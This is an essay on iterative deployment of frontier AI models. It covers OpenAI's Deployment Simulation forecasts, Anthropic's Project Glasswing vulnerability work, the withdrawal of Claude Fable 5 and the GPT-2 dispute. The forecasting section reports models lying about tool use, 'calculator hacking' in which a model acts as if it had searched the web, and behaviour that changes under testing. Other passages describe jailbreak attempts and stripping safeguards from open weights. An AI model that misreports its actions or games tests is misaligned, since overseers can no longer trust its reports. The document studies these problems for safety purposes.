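Mowshowitz suggests GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, as past examples. These only weakly support his main point, because he says only that they felt like breaks and does not name a precaution that each one defeated. Anthropic's experience in 2026 offers better examples. Its classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests, had for years blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By June, Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough. It had asked Mythos-class models to predict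 how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic decided to keep its new public model, Claude Fable 5, from answering most questions about biology and chemistry.

Cybersecurity had changed even faster. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months before it announced Mythos Preview, had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests.

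Even so, Anthropic's earlier releases helped. It built Fable 5's classifiers by extending the ones it already ran. When they block a request, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic could offer this substitute because Opus 4.8 was already in public use. The earlier releases had taught Anthropic how to build the safeguards, but it still had to work out what Fable 5's should cover.

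Mowshowitz thinks that making models available does more good than harm, and he supports iterative deployment for now if developers take proper precautions and use it "in part to figure out when to stop". If the danger is growing exponentially, a developer that waits for visible harm will respond too late. Mowshowitz also worries that once every company is in the habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready, it becomes harder for any of them to wait. A developer would therefore do better to decide in advance what would make it stop. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed internal tests and a failure of containment, so they were not prompted by customers' experience.

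### Forecasting a new model from old conversations

Some of the best evidence that lessons carry over comes from Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method of using conversations with one model to predict how often the next will misbehave (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, discards the old model's reply, and has the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about tool use. If 10 replies in 100,000 show one kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI predicts the same rate after release. After release, it checks real conversations in the same way and compares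 the results.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the frequency of a fault changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses for its safety reports.

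Models are also bad at distinguishing simulated conversations from real ones, so a simulation is less likely to elicit good behavior that occurs only during testing. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test.

The simulation did less well on GPT-5.4, the only model for which the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Overall, it was no more accurate than assuming that each fault would be as common as in the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 faults, including 8 of the 11 whose frequency had changed substantially. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true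 figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They think the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched the product perfectly.

The simple assumption did well because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories. Lessons carried over partly because little had changed. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to "any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what models can do. People would probably ask a much stronger model for new kinds of things, and old conversations would not contain those requests.

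In a more encouraging second experiment, the team repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. Everyday requests from before reasoning models arrived still helped predict how those models would behave two or three years later.

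The method is much worse at finding rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations. Many of the worst dangers from a jump, such as a model helping with a devastating cyberattack, are likely to be rare in this sense.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, which had outgrown most of Anthropic's existing tests, was also the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. Old conversations might have predicted how the model would treat ordinary users, but they could not have shown what a skilled attacker could do with it.

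Developers can also get some of the benefit of Deployment Simulation without releasing a model publicly. OpenAI used about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. Letting an untested model act on live systems would have been dangerous, so another model imitated their responses. When that model had access to the relevant code and records of past responses, an AI judge could hardly tell its imitations from real responses.

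### What defenders did with their head start

Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April so that defenders could use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. The founding members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 50 partners initially received the model.

By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations publicly reported more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in any month before Mythos Preview. Part of the increase may be due to more people looking for flaws.

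Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, had a harder time. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 of them and reported its findings to their maintainers. Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, recorded the number of reports and patches as of 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for early November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
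| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports. Anthropic had also found tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody outside the company had yet checked.

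These figures make the backlog look somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release unannounced, and it sent more than 3,000 of the reports without independent checks, so some are probably mistaken. Many of the flaws are also less serious than they first appeared. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the public records about five months into the project. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, while its detailed ledger listed 202. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about such flaws, but anyone can check these discrepancies.

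Anthropic agrees that people can't verify and fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixed flaws in their own software much faster, and customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

The success with Opus 4.7 counts in favour of incremental release, because a model weaker than Mythos Preview was already doing useful defensive work. But many organisations seem to have needed the announcement of a jump before they treated the problem as urgent. Anthropic says that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, and that Project Glasswing prompted other organisations to use them.

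Rivals soon began to catch up. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI may have reached that level sooner, since it issued its warning about Astra exactly four months after Project Glasswing began. The two companies measure cyber danger differently, so the comparison is rough. Open-weight models were slower to catch up, and Kimi K3 was still well behind the frontier at hacking in July. A browser maker was able to repair hundreds of flaws within four months, but after almost seven months volunteers had patched only about an eighth of the reported open-source flaws.

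### From selected partners to the public

On 2 June Anthropic also announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It said it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 and said the safeguards were ready. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had taken less than three months to go from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to offering a public version.

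Fable 5 came out 63 days after Project Glasswing began. By convention, people who discover a software flaw give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Even for flaws that Anthropic reported on the project's first day, that deadline had not passed when Fable 5 came out.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but Anthropic released the jump in capability only for some subjects. The public immediately received better programming, vision and office work, while classifiers sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected distillation attempts, to Opus 4.8.

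This gives the public most of the benefit, but the dangerous abilities are still in the model, and only the safeguards keep users from reaching them. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a range of forbidden behaviour, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

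Three days after the release, the US government effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

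Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it blocked harmless programming requests more often too. Anthropic can also loosen restrictions, and it later allowed Fable 5.1 to do some searching for flaws that Fable 5 would have refused.

The episode shows that a company can withdraw a closed model almost immediately and release it again with a fix. It is less clear whether this model needed to be withdrawn. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the earlier models still made it easier for investigators to tell whether the technique had exposed a new danger or an ability that people already had. Advocates of gradual release seldom mention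 this benefit.

Withdrawing a model does not erase what users obtained while it was available, such as code for an attack or answers they can use to train a rival model. Withdrawal also does more harm to businesses the longer they have relied on the model.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer can switch off a closed model because every request goes to computers it controls. Copies of an open-weight model run on other people's machines, and they keep working even if the developer deletes the original and changes the licence. Their owners can also pass them on. If Fable 5's weights had been public in June, Anthropic's suspension would not have stopped people from running their own copies.

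The safeguards are also easier to remove. A classifier is a separate program, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. Further fine-tuning can weaken the model's own refusals, as DeepSeek acknowledged about R1. OpenAI therefore thinks a developer who shares weights should consider how a malicious person could modify them.

A later algorithmic advance makes this especially difficult, because the developer has to judge both the model as it is now and what people might turn it into with methods that nobody has invented yet. DeepSeek, for instance, used examples from R1 to turn Alibaba's downloadable models into much stronger reasoners. That result was useful, but a new training method could give a dangerous ability to old models already on many thousands of computers, and no later decision about releases could prevent that jump.

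For this reason, Mowshowitz distinguishes between open and closed iterative deployment. He thinks developers can responsibly release closed models much more aggressively, because they have better options if something goes wrong. A developer that wants to release a model's weights can get some of this protection by first offering the model through its own service for several months. It would learn about common problems while it could still act on them, though it would learn less about what people might do after modifying the model.

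### The dispute over GPT-2

In a 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its old belief that AGI would arrive in a jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, publicly objected that the company was rewriting its history. He regarded GPT-2 as an early case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released it in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He thought this approach had not depended on expecting a jump to AGI. He also worried that OpenAI now seemed to treat concerns as alarmist without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

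OpenAI appears to have softened the passage since. In the version Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI described caution "disproportionate to their apparent power" and said it didn't release GPT-2. In the current version, it describes "outsized caution" and says it "initially" didn't release the model, but still attributes the decision to the older view.

Brundage is right about what OpenAI did during the nine months of GPT-2's release. Mowshowitz also defends the caution, noting that critics wanted an immediate open release of the full model when nobody knew what its effects would be. Not much happened in the end, but he thinks the point of iterative deployment is to test guesses about a model's effects while the developer can still turn it off.

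This last argument does not quite fit GPT-2. People could download each version, so OpenAI could not turn one off after releasing it and could only decide not to release the next. The delay between stages was therefore more important, because it was OpenAI's only safeguard of this kind.

OpenAI's account also has some merit. In 2019 the company delayed GPT-2's full release because it feared what the model might do, with little evidence that it was doing harm. Such delays slow outside research, and repeated false alarms make people less likely to believe a real warning.

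Still, a harmless outcome does not show that a precaution was mistaken. If each delayed model has a 5% chance of causing serious damage, about 19 out of 20 delays will look unnecessary afterwards. Whether they were worthwhile depends on how bad the damage could have been, how much of it the delay would have prevented and what people lost by waiting. Few people needed GPT-2 urgently, so they lost little by waiting nine months. If a leading model were held back for nine months today, its users and developer would lose far more, and a rival might release something similar in the meantime.

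In practice, the leading companies have moved closer to Brundage's view. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra while it strengthened its security. A developer that can't yet tell how dangerous a model is can learn more by taking a smaller step, which fits the purpose of iterative deployment. Withholding a model works against that purpose if nobody uses the time to learn or prepare. OpenAI spent the months between the stages of GPT-2's release looking for misuse, and Anthropic's partners spent the nine weeks before Fable 5 repairing their software.
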